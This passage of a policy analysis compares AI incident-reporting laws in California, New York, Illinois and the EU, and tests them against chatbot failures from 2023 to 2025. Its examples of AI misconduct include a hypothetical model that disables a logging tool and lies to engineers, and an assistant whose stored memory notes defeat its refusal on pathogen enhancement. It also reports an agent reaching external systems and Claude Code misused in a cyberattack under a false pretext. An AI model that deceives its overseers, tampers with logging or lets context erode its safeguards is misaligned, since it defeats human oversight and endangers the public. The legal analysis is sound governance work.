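| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Reportable event | Four limbs | The same four limbs | The same four limbs |
| Time limit | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief that it did | Learning enough for a reasonable belief that it occurred |
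| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
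| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| First annual summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's guide, notes that 72 hours is much shorter than California's 15 days. The rule for when the reporting period begins may matter just as much. Suppose a developer finds logs on 1 March that give it good reason to believe its model has deceived it in a reportable way, and confirms this on 20 March. The report is due on 4 March in New York and Illinois. In California, it is due on 16 March if the developer "discovered" the incident when it found the logs, but not until 4 April if discovery means confirmation. From 2027, a developer with users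 across the country will probably work to the shortest deadline, so California might also receive its reports early.

None of these time limits starts until the developer knows anything about an incident. California, New York and Illinois do not require general monitoring of released models, so a developer that learns of an incident six months after it happened can still report it on time.

New York's new office can make rules to implement the law, and it may consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. This could become important for systems that change, because the office could ask for some of what California's list leaves out, such as what caused the incident and what the developer changed in response. The office's annual report can also recommend amendments to the law, as can the one in Illinois. California has assigned its Department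 of Technology a yearly review of the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not of the definition of a critical safety incident.

Illinois requires an independent audit, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither of the other two laws has anything like it. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year and give the auditor access to the unredacted documents. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

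The audit covers the law's section on frameworks and transparency. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check directly whether the developer reported everything it should have. But the developer must follow its framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to incidents. A good auditor could therefore check whether the developer does the monitoring it describes. No regulator in the other two states has to check this.

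All three laws also let a developer comply with a federal standard instead, once the state has designated one that is at least as strict on incident reporting, or substantially equivalent. New York would still require a copy of each incident report. In California, a report to the federal government alone could be enough, so the state might know less about incidents than it does now.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

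SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, but the Act requires only that it describe how the company "approaches" them. New York's wording is somewhat firmer, since the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten topics. Neither law specifies how a developer should monitor a model in use, so the relevant commitments are largely those that companies have chosen to make.

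Anthropic's main document is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. A rewrite in February introduced regular Risk Reports, which Anthropic describes in its changelog as quantifying risk "across all our deployed models". These reports are useful for systems that change because, unlike a report written for the launch of one model, they can include what the company has learned since launch, such as how people combine its models with new tools. The policy also sets rules for external review of the reports, covering how Anthropic selects the reviewers and what access they get.

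How much these reports reveal about changes after release will depend on what Anthropic looks for and chooses to include. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the Risk Reports as valuable for transparency but adds that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". External review should help, but a reviewer who reads a company's account of its risks is not directly examining the raw evidence of how people use its models. The reports are also about catastrophic risk, so they would be unlikely to mention an assistant that had started to leave out advice to see a pharmacist.

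OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, focuses on three areas of capability, one of which is biology and chemistry. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal tests. OpenAI's post from the same month, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), refers to strengthening its monitoring "across all stages of the training process". That is mostly a promise about models in development, and it gives customers little information about how OpenAI will monitor the models they already use.

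OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code. The framework states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including after deployment. It lists post-release monitoring among the sources for these assessments, along with investigations of any serious incidents or critical safety incidents. But "may" does not commit OpenAI to reassess any particular model after release, and the passage sets no schedule for doing so.

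### Which promises are binding

Before these laws, a developer that broke a promise in its framework risked little more than its reputation. Under SB 53, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million, the same maximum as for failing to report an incident. The law also bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about how it is implementing the framework, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. In principle, then, a large developer that promises in its framework to monitor its models is legally required to do so.

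For this to work, the promise has to be specific enough that someone can tell if the company breaks it. If a developer promises to re-test each released model every six months, the Attorney General can check the dates. If it says only that it "may" assess a model again after deployment, it can do nothing and still comply. OpenAI's sentence on assessment after release has this second kind of wording. Anthropic's commitment to publish reports covering its deployed models is firmer because outsiders can see whether a report has appeared, though it is harder for them to tell whether the report is complete.

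It can also be unclear which document is legally binding. Anthropic's announcement of the February rewrite (Anthropic, 2026) calls the Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework". SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, a definition that seems broad enough to include the policy. But a developer could publish one document to satisfy the law and keep another for its wider ambitions, and argue that only the first is enforceable. OpenAI's arrangement could raise this question, since the company says its Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. No court appears to have ruled on this question.

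The legal duty to share information is clearest for notices to governments. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident whether or not its framework promises to. A promise to share more than the law requires would become enforceable only if it were definite and in the right document. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as relying on companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. The report concludes that California will still need to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

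Developers can also change their promises. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. The developer does not need the state's permission, even to remove a commitment to monitor or re-test its models. The penalty for breaking a framework may encourage companies to weaken their commitments, because a vague framework is easier to comply with than a demanding one. Commenting on Anthropic's rewrite of its framework, GovAI says it is better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company won't follow in practice. That seems right as a matter of honesty, but if a company withdraws a promise to re-test its models, the law does not otherwise require it to re-test them.

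## Must harm occur before an incident is reportable?

Lawmakers can define a reportable event by harm or by hazard. Under a harm-based definition, nobody has to report anything until there has been an injury, damage or a breach of someone's rights. A hazard-based definition also covers things that could plausibly lead to harm, such as a near miss, a safeguard that failed without consequences, or a dangerous capability that testers find in a model already on the market. The choice matters a lot for systems that change after release, because the harm may come months after the change that made it possible, and under a harm-based definition nobody has to tell the authority in the meantime.

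*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that there was still no consensus definition of an AI incident in July 2025. Its own working definition covers both events that caused harm and near misses. The OECD's scheme is more useful for comparing laws because it separates AI incidents, which have led to harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to it. The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework gives regulators 29 common criteria for describing an event, but it leaves countries to fit them into their own laws and does not settle which events a company must report.

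### The EU and California definitions in OECD terms

| Reportable event | What must already have happened | OECD class |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 3(49)** | | |
| Harm to health | Death or serious harm | Incident |
| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | Incident |
| Fundamental rights | Breach of a legal obligation | Incident |
| Property or the environment | Serious harm | Incident |
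| **California, SB 53** | | |
| Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft or alteration | Death or injury | Incident |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm from the risk materialising | Incident |
| Loss of control | Death or injury | Incident |
| Deception of the developer | Deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Hazard |

All four categories in the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident require harm. The fundamental rights category does not require an injury, but the OECD counts a breach of the legal protections for those rights as a harm in itself. The definition also mentions malfunctions, but only those that lead to one of the four harms count. The voluntary Code of Practice's rule on stolen model weights, by contrast, is hazard-based, so a theft can be reportable before it causes harm.

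SB 53's 24-hour rule on imminent risks applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses the risk, so an event that fits none of that term's four limbs doesn't trigger the rule, however dangerous it is. The rule therefore doesn't add a second hazard-based duty to the one in the limb on deception.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, lists changes the bill's sponsors had made to meet opposition, including narrowing some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". The findings at the start of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) still describe a broader purpose for reporting, which is to let the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But a new capability is a hazard, and under the final definition a developer can find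 one in a released model without having to file an incident report.

### SB 53's limb on deception

The deception limb requires no injury, but its other conditions are hard to meet. A model that openly ignores an order to stop has deceived nobody, so its conduct could only fall under the loss-of-control limb, which requires a death or injury.

The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Read literally, the word "this" limits the exclusion to tests designed to elicit deception. If a model being tested on software repair switches off a logging tool and tells the engineers that it is still running, the exclusion does not apply, because the developer designed the test to measure coding. It would apply if the developer had planted the logging tool to see whether the model would tamper with it. A developer that describes all its tests as checks for deception,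 among other things, could therefore try to exclude many incidents from reporting.

The exclusion is hardest to defend once the model is in use. If a test in May shows that a model released in March will deceive its developer under certain conditions, customers may already be creating those conditions.

The last condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". An increase needs a baseline, and SB 53 does not specify one. Suppose a developer raises its estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent after the episode. The estimated risk has doubled, but the developer could argue in good faith that a rise of a tenth of a percentage point is not material. If the baseline is the developer's own last assessment, a company that had already rated deception as a serious danger might conclude that the episode did not raise its estimate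 of the risk, while a more complacent company would have to report the same behaviour. The comparison is even harder if the system has changed since that assessment.

The word "demonstrates" also requires strong evidence. One lie about a logging tool is evidence that a model is less trustworthy than its developer believed, but it is weak evidence about the risk of an event that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. I expect few reports under this criterion, even from developers that take it seriously.

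### Definitions with a lower threshold

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, would have covered many more hazards. A "safety incident" was either a known case of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, or one of four kinds of event:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
- theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
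- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model.

These events counted only if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". This test resembled the last condition of SB 53's deception category, but it omitted the word "materially" and applied to a much wider range of events. A theft of model weights could have been reportable before the thief used them. New York dropped this test when it adopted California's four categories.

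Federal agencies have since taken a different approach. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, and two security agencies, NSA and CISA. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and that compromise either the limits the operator set on the task or the means of human oversight. These actions "may or may not affect an external party". A "control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

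This definition is easier to apply than a test of whether something could plausibly lead to harm, because a developer can compare what an agent did with what it was permitted to do, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Developers still have to use some judgement, because the definition covers implicit as well as explicit limits and the word "significant" is open to argument.

### One hazard under each definition

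A hypothetical general assistant has memory and is built on a model that counts as a frontier model in California and as one with systemic risk in the EU. In a new chat, it refuses to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily. Over three months of ordinary conversation with one account, it stores notes that the user runs a secure laboratory, likes complete protocols and finds warnings tiresome. With those notes, it answers the same question in expert detail. The account belongs to an outside researcher, who tells the developer. According to the logs, no other user has received such an answer, though thousands of accounts contain similar notes.

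This is clearly a hazard in the OECD's terms, but less clearly a near miss, because the only event was the researcher's test and she was never going to use the answer. A scheme that covers harm and near misses but not other hazards might exclude it.

Under EU rules, there is no serious incident to report because nobody has suffered any of the four harms. If the developer has signed the Code of Practice, it could still have to send the AI Office an updated model report because of the discovery. That update would probably be the most useful legal notice here, though the Code does not treat it as an incident report.

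SB 53 would not require an incident report, even though its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon. The weights are secure, the risk has not materialised, no loss of control has hurt anyone, and the model has not deceived its developer. The state's public reporting channel is also for critical safety incidents, so it does not cover the researcher's finding either.

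The original RAISE Act might have required a report if the model's training to refuse such requests counts as a technical control. A set of harmless-looking notes defeated that training, and the researcher's transcript is fairly good evidence of increased risk. The federal definition probably would not cover the case, because it is aimed at agents that exceed their instructions, and this assistant did what its user asked.

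Suppose someone else finds the same weakness and infects three people, one of whom dies. A developer that has signed the EU Code would have to report the death within ten days of learning that its model was involved. In California, the developer could still argue that nothing reportable had happened, since three victims is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk and it isn't obvious that anyone lost control of the model. A law can therefore miss serious events either by requiring that harm has already occurred or by requiring a great deal of it.

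### The case for reporting hazards, and the case against

The main argument for hazard-based reporting is that it gives people time to act. In the invented case, the developer could clear the notes or restrict the memory feature before anyone was hurt, and other developers could check whether their own assistants had the same weakness. A report filed after a death may describe a version that has since been replaced, which makes the cause harder to find.

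Hazard reports also provide more data. Catastrophes are rare, and regulators shouldn't have to wait for many of them to see a pattern. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that a body of reports could show which control failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which events look alarming in tests but rarely progress towards harm. Regulators could then stop asking about any alarming results that turn out to matter little.

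GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses. It also recommends that the duty cover incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use of its models. Its evidence is that the public learned of that year's serious incidents from independent research and from disclosures by developers, government evaluators and companies that AI agents had breached. California officials said that even the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

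The most practical objection to requiring reports of harmless failures is their volume. Suppose a popular assistant holds a billion conversations a day and a safeguard fails harmlessly in one out of every ten million. That one product would produce 100 failures a day, or 36,500 a year. Most would be near-duplicates, and a small staff could easily miss the one that mattered. Singer, Bateman and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. Under the federal guidance, developers should set up severity scoring for control incidents and near misses, but the guidance leaves incident severity scores for future work.

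A vague reporting standard makes the volume problem worse. Almost any capable model could plausibly contribute to harm, so a cautious company might report every odd result while a less cautious one reported almost none. The regulator would then have more reports about the cautious company and might wrongly conclude that its models were more dangerous.

Another risk is that a report on the pathogen assistant would explain how to get past its safeguards, possibly before the developer had a fix. Security researchers face the same problem with software flaws and commonly give the vendor time to fix them before publishing. Confidential reporting reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because each additional recipient could leak the details. Hoefer adds that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when.

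These objections seem strongest against a duty to report *every* hazard. They are much weaker against a duty to report a few specific events, such as the theft of a model's weights or the discovery that a released model has a capability its developer had said would require stronger safeguards. A developer can recognise these events without guessing at remote consequences, and there should be few enough reports for someone to read each one. Bommasani and colleagues point out that policymakers should state what they want a threshold to achieve before choosing one. A harm-based threshold makes sense for accountability after an injury, but California's stated aim of responding to emerging capabilities requires at least some reports of hazards.

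### Near misses in aviation

Aviation is the usual precedent for reporting near misses. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to other airlines.

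The US government created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send it confidential accounts of mistakes and close calls. It receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it removes names before it shares the reports. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, as long as there was no accident or crime.

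These figures show that a near-miss system can handle a large volume of reports, but not how many accidents it has prevented or, because reporting is voluntary, how often near misses happen. In the invented example, a single product would generate 36,500 reports a year, more than a third of NASA's total.

Some AI proposals draw on aviation directly. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with aviation, civilian nuclear power and life-sciences research that people could misuse, calling them all "security-critical". It calls for a legally mandated incident regime for deployed AI systems. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, draw lessons from other sectors' reporting systems and favour combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.

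The hybrid is closer to what aviation does. US operators must notify the accident investigators immediately of any accident and of certain listed events, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt. NASA's voluntary system collects reports of lesser events, which are much more numerous. Copying only the voluntary part would leave out the duty to report the worst hazards, and requiring a report of every near miss would go further than aviation does.

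Aviation also has clearer measures of danger. US guidance treats two aircraft passing within 500 feet of each other, with a possibility of collision, as a near mid-air collision. There is no comparable threshold for judging how close a chatbot's answer came to causing a disaster. NASA's reports also come from individuals who were there, whereas SB 53 puts the reporting duty on the company. An engineer may be willing to report a mistake in exchange for protection, but the company may have more to lose by doing so.

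### California's plans to widen the definition

California began to reconsider its threshold after the agent incidents of 2026. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, he asked how to extend companies' reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

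The resulting report came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the proposal on definitions in general terms, as a plan to "expand safety incident reporting", alongside wider proposals on testing and emergency shutdown. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report's proposals would also cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, which is shorter than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If the legislature both shortens the deadline and widens the definition, the state will receive more reports, and developers will have had less time to check them.

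The recommendations do not change the law, and legislators cannot introduce new bills until 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to quickly put "full incident reporting" into law. CalMatters notes that the report covers only catastrophic risk, so it offers little on everyday harms such as bad medical advice, which SB 53 already leaves out.

If the legislature drops the requirement for an injury when it defines "loss of control", agents that break out of a test environment could become reportable even when they hurt nobody. The pathogen assistant probably still would not be, because it only answered a question in its chat window. To cover that case, the new definition would also have to include dangerous capabilities discovered after release.

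## Would the chatbot failures of 2023 to 2025 have been reportable?

Most of the best-known chatbot failures happened before the EU's reporting duties or SB 53 took effect, but applying the laws' definitions to them is a good test of what the laws would catch. The test assumes that the laws were already in force and that the events happened in Europe as well as in the United States. The second assumption is needed because Article 73 of the AI Act directs reports to the member state where the incident occurred, and the deaths discussed below all happened in the United States.

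### Which models the laws would have covered

None of the products was a high-risk system. They were general chatbots, a companion app and a coding tool, and their developers did not offer them for any of the Act's listed sensitive uses. That leaves Article 55 as the only EU route to a report.

OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's 2025 models would probably all have counted as models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter named Claude 4 Opus as an example in their statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also said they had assumed that the chapter's duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Character.AI, a start-up that ran a companion app on its own models, was probably not one of them, though it has not published how much computing power it used.

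California's threshold is ten times higher, and it applies to the model involved as well as to the company. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power that went into GPT-4 and GPT-4o falls between the two thresholds, and that Grok 3's is above both. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, a frontier developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving its smaller models. If Epoch's estimate is right, OpenAI would have had no duty in California to report any incident involving GPT-4o.

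### Strange behaviour in public: Bing and Grok

In February 2023 Microsoft began a public trial of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4. Within about a week users were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

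Microsoft blamed long sessions, which it said could confuse the model about which question it was answering. Ten days after the launch, the company limited conversations to five turns. The problem may not have been new. In November 2022, during an earlier trial, a user had complained on a Microsoft support forum about similar behaviour.

Bing's conversations would not have been reportable under either law. Roose said he had trouble sleeping afterwards, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a psychological disease as serious only when it keeps a person from significant life activities. The guidance is for high-risk systems, but it interprets the same definition of a serious incident that Article 55 uses. In California, even if the conversations counted as a "loss of control", they would have been reportable only if they had caused death or bodily injury.

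Grok is a chatbot that replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without authorisation, and promised to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

SB 53's first limb covers unauthorised modification, but only of a model's weights. Grok's instructions are text given to the model before it answers, so an unauthorised edit to them would fall outside this limb even if somebody were hurt. This is an odd omission for a law about systems that change after release, because editing instructions is much easier than altering weights, and in this case it was enough to change Grok's answers across X.

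On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. According to xAI, an update had brought back old instructions for Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. The faulty instructions were live for 16 hours, and the company said the underlying model was not the cause. Users again called attention to the posts the same day.

Grok's July posts are the harder case under EU law. Nobody is known to have been physically hurt, but a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights can also count as a serious incident. EU law requires member states to criminalise public incitement to racial hatred, and large platforms have duties concerning illegal content. But the draft guidance limits this part of the definition to breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. Its examples are discriminatory recruitment,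 credit scoring and biometric identification. The posts reached a large audience, but a regulator would still have to identify the obligation that xAI had breached.

### Three deaths and the lawsuits that followed

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Most people first heard of the case in October 2024, when his mother sued the company, alleging that the app had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. Little is public about how the model changed while he was using it.

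A federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 the family agreed to settle with Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the start-up's technology and hired its founders. No court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September. His parents found the conversations after he died and sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him detailed instructions. Their complaint says OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If that is correct, its systems were flagging the danger while he was alive, although no person appears to have acted on it.

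The family's amended complaint also alleges that in February 2025, after release, OpenAI relaxed its rules on how ChatGPT should handle conversations about suicide. OpenAI has separately acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, describes a court filing in which the company says Raine had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began at age 11. The filing adds that he said people he trusted had ignored his requests for help. OpenAI says the complaint quotes selectively from the chat logs. The logs remain under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's account.

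In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Lawsuits allege that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him and told him he was not crazy, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The Wall Street Journal reported the chatbot's role about three weeks after the deaths, drawing partly on conversations he had posted online. It also reported that he had switched on ChatGPT's memory, which could have carried his delusions from one conversation into the next.

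Two cases concern the Connecticut deaths, one for Adams's estate in a California state court and one for Soelberg's in federal court. OpenAI asked for the federal case to be thrown out because of the state case. On 13 April 2026 a federal judge refused, reasoning that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death is a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the allegations are true.

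A San Francisco judge has grouped the Adams and Raine cases with others for pre-trial proceedings. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases at the start of February. According to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, the coordination order found that the cases raise common questions of law and fact. The order did not find that ChatGPT had caused any of the deaths.

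*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints filed on 13 and 14 October. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. Four of the others are private suits that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the San Francisco proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, whose father spoke to the broadcaster KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026). The families were still pursuing their claims on 1 December, and no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused a death.

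### Did the chatbots "directly or indirectly" lead to the deaths?

Death is the clearest harm on the EU's list, so the harder question is causation. Under the draft guidance, an incident or malfunction is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. Causes can also be indirect. The guidance's examples include a doctor who gives a patient the wrong treatment after relying on a system that misread a medical image.

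In that example, the link still counts even though a person's decision comes between the software and the harm. The same reasoning could apply to a suicide or a murder, although the guidance mentions neither. The words "in its concrete form" also help, because they refer to the death that actually happened. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts would be relevant evidence, but they would not settle whether he would have died that day, in that way, without ChatGPT.

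OpenAI's best argument is that the same guidance excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use". In its court filing, the company attributes Raine's death to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It points out that its terms prohibit users from seeking advice on self-harm.

That defence is a weaker argument against reporting than it looks, because the guidance includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and a company that bans a use in its terms has evidently foreseen it. A company would struggle to argue that it didn't expect a distressed teenager to talk to a popular chatbot about suicide.

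A developer also does not need to be certain before it reports, because under the Code it is enough to "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to a death, directly or indirectly. The Code says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so OpenAI could have reported Raine's death and still contested the lawsuit. If OpenAI first learned of its model's involvement from the complaint the family filed on 26 August 2025, the Code's ten days would have run out on 5 September, almost five months after Raine died.

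Under the Code, a full report should include any patterns from monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. OpenAI might have had to tell the AI Office how often its systems flagged conversations like Raine's, which would have helped show whether his case was isolated.

The EU definition also covers non-fatal cases. The Code expressly includes serious *mental* harm, and the draft guidance counts conditions that require a hospital stay. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists a suit by Jacob Irwin, who says he needed psychiatric hospital treatment after ChatGPT encouraged his delusions. If his allegations are true, his case would meet the EU's harm test, but it might not meet California's, because most of that definition depends on death or *bodily* injury.

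### Why SB 53 would probably have missed the deaths

A single death can satisfy SB 53's loss-of-control provision, so the plaintiffs' best argument would be that a developer has lost control of a chatbot once its safeguards stop working. OpenAI's statement about long conversations partly supports this argument. The company wanted ChatGPT to direct people in crisis towards help, and the suits allege that the chatbot did the opposite.

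On that reading, however, almost any malfunction that injured someone would count as a loss of control, which is far broader than the term suggests. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk mentions a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which sounds more like a system that resists or escapes people than one that gives a terrible answer. A court could take the broader view, but a developer would probably conclude that it did not have to file a report.

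The catastrophic risk provision is no more likely to apply, because it requires a single incident and the growing number of lawsuits does not amount to one. In Connecticut, Soelberg himself engaged in the conduct that would count as murder, whereas the definition requires the model to have done so.

### The espionage campaign run with Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The company attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It said the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions.

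The attackers had connected Claude to hacking tools and told it that it was working for a security firm carrying out defensive tests. This changed the setup around the model, but Anthropic did not report any change to the model itself.

Anthropic noticed the campaign itself in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating it, closing accounts and notifying victims. It said it also coordinated with authorities, but did not name them. It described the campaign publicly about two months after noticing it.

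The Code would have required a report within five days, because its category of "serious cybersecurity breach" expressly includes cyberattacks. The Act's definition is less clear. It does not mention cyberattacks, so data theft would be reportable only if it counted as serious harm to property or fit another category.

SB 53 probably would not have required a report, even though its definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks. The definition covers only cyberattacks carried out with "no meaningful human oversight", and people approved the main steps here. There is also no evidence of damage near $1 billion. Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, but it was misleading the attackers, not Anthropic, so the deception provision would not apply either.

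### The results

"Arguable" in this table includes answers that depend on facts the developer has not published. The incident columns show whether the event fits the definition, assuming the law covers the model. The April 2025 row covers an OpenAI update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

| Case | Does the law cover the model? | EU serious incident? | SB 53 critical safety incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
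| Bing's long conversations, February 2023 | EU: yes. California: no | No: no "serious harm to a person's health" | No: no "death or bodily injury" |
| Death of Sewell Setzer, February 2024 | EU: arguable. California: no | Arguable: "directly or indirectly leads to" a death | No: no "loss of control" in the ordinary sense |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | EU: yes. California: arguable | No: no established "serious harm to a person's health" | No: no established "death or bodily injury" |
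| Death of Adam Raine, April 2025 | EU: yes. California: arguable | Arguable: "directly or indirectly leads to" a death | No: no "loss of control" in the ordinary sense |
| Grok's altered instructions, May 2025 | EU: yes. California: yes | No: no clear "infringement of obligations under Union law" | No: the instructions are not "model weights" |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | EU: yes. California: yes | Arguable: obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights" | No: no "death or bodily injury" |
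| Connecticut murder-suicide, August 2025 | EU: yes. California: arguable | Arguable: "directly or indirectly leads to" a death | No: no "loss of control" in the ordinary sense |
| Espionage with Claude, disclosed November 2025 | EU: yes. California: arguable | Yes under the Code: "serious cybersecurity breach". Arguable under the Act: "serious harm to property" | No: the attackers kept "meaningful human oversight" |

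The EU's definition covers these cases considerably better than California's. A single death may meet the EU definition, depending on causation, whereas SB 53 would probably not have required a report on any of the eight failures. This is partly deliberate, since California's legislature was concerned with catastrophes. But it means the state could have learned of all eight from the press even if developers had complied fully with SB 53.

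Neither law covers disturbing behaviour that injures nobody, such as Bing's threats and Grok's remarks in May. The omission probably did little damage in those two cases, because users published the evidence and the companies reacted within days. In the cases involving deaths, by contrast, the conversations were mostly private, and Setzer's and Raine's families learned what the chatbots had said only after their sons had died.

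### Do companion-chatbot laws fill the gap?

Some states have passed separate laws on chatbots that act as friends or partners. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has no computing threshold, so it can apply to a company like Character.AI. It covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions for products such as customer-service bots. It less clearly covers a general assistant like ChatGPT, though many people use it for companionship.

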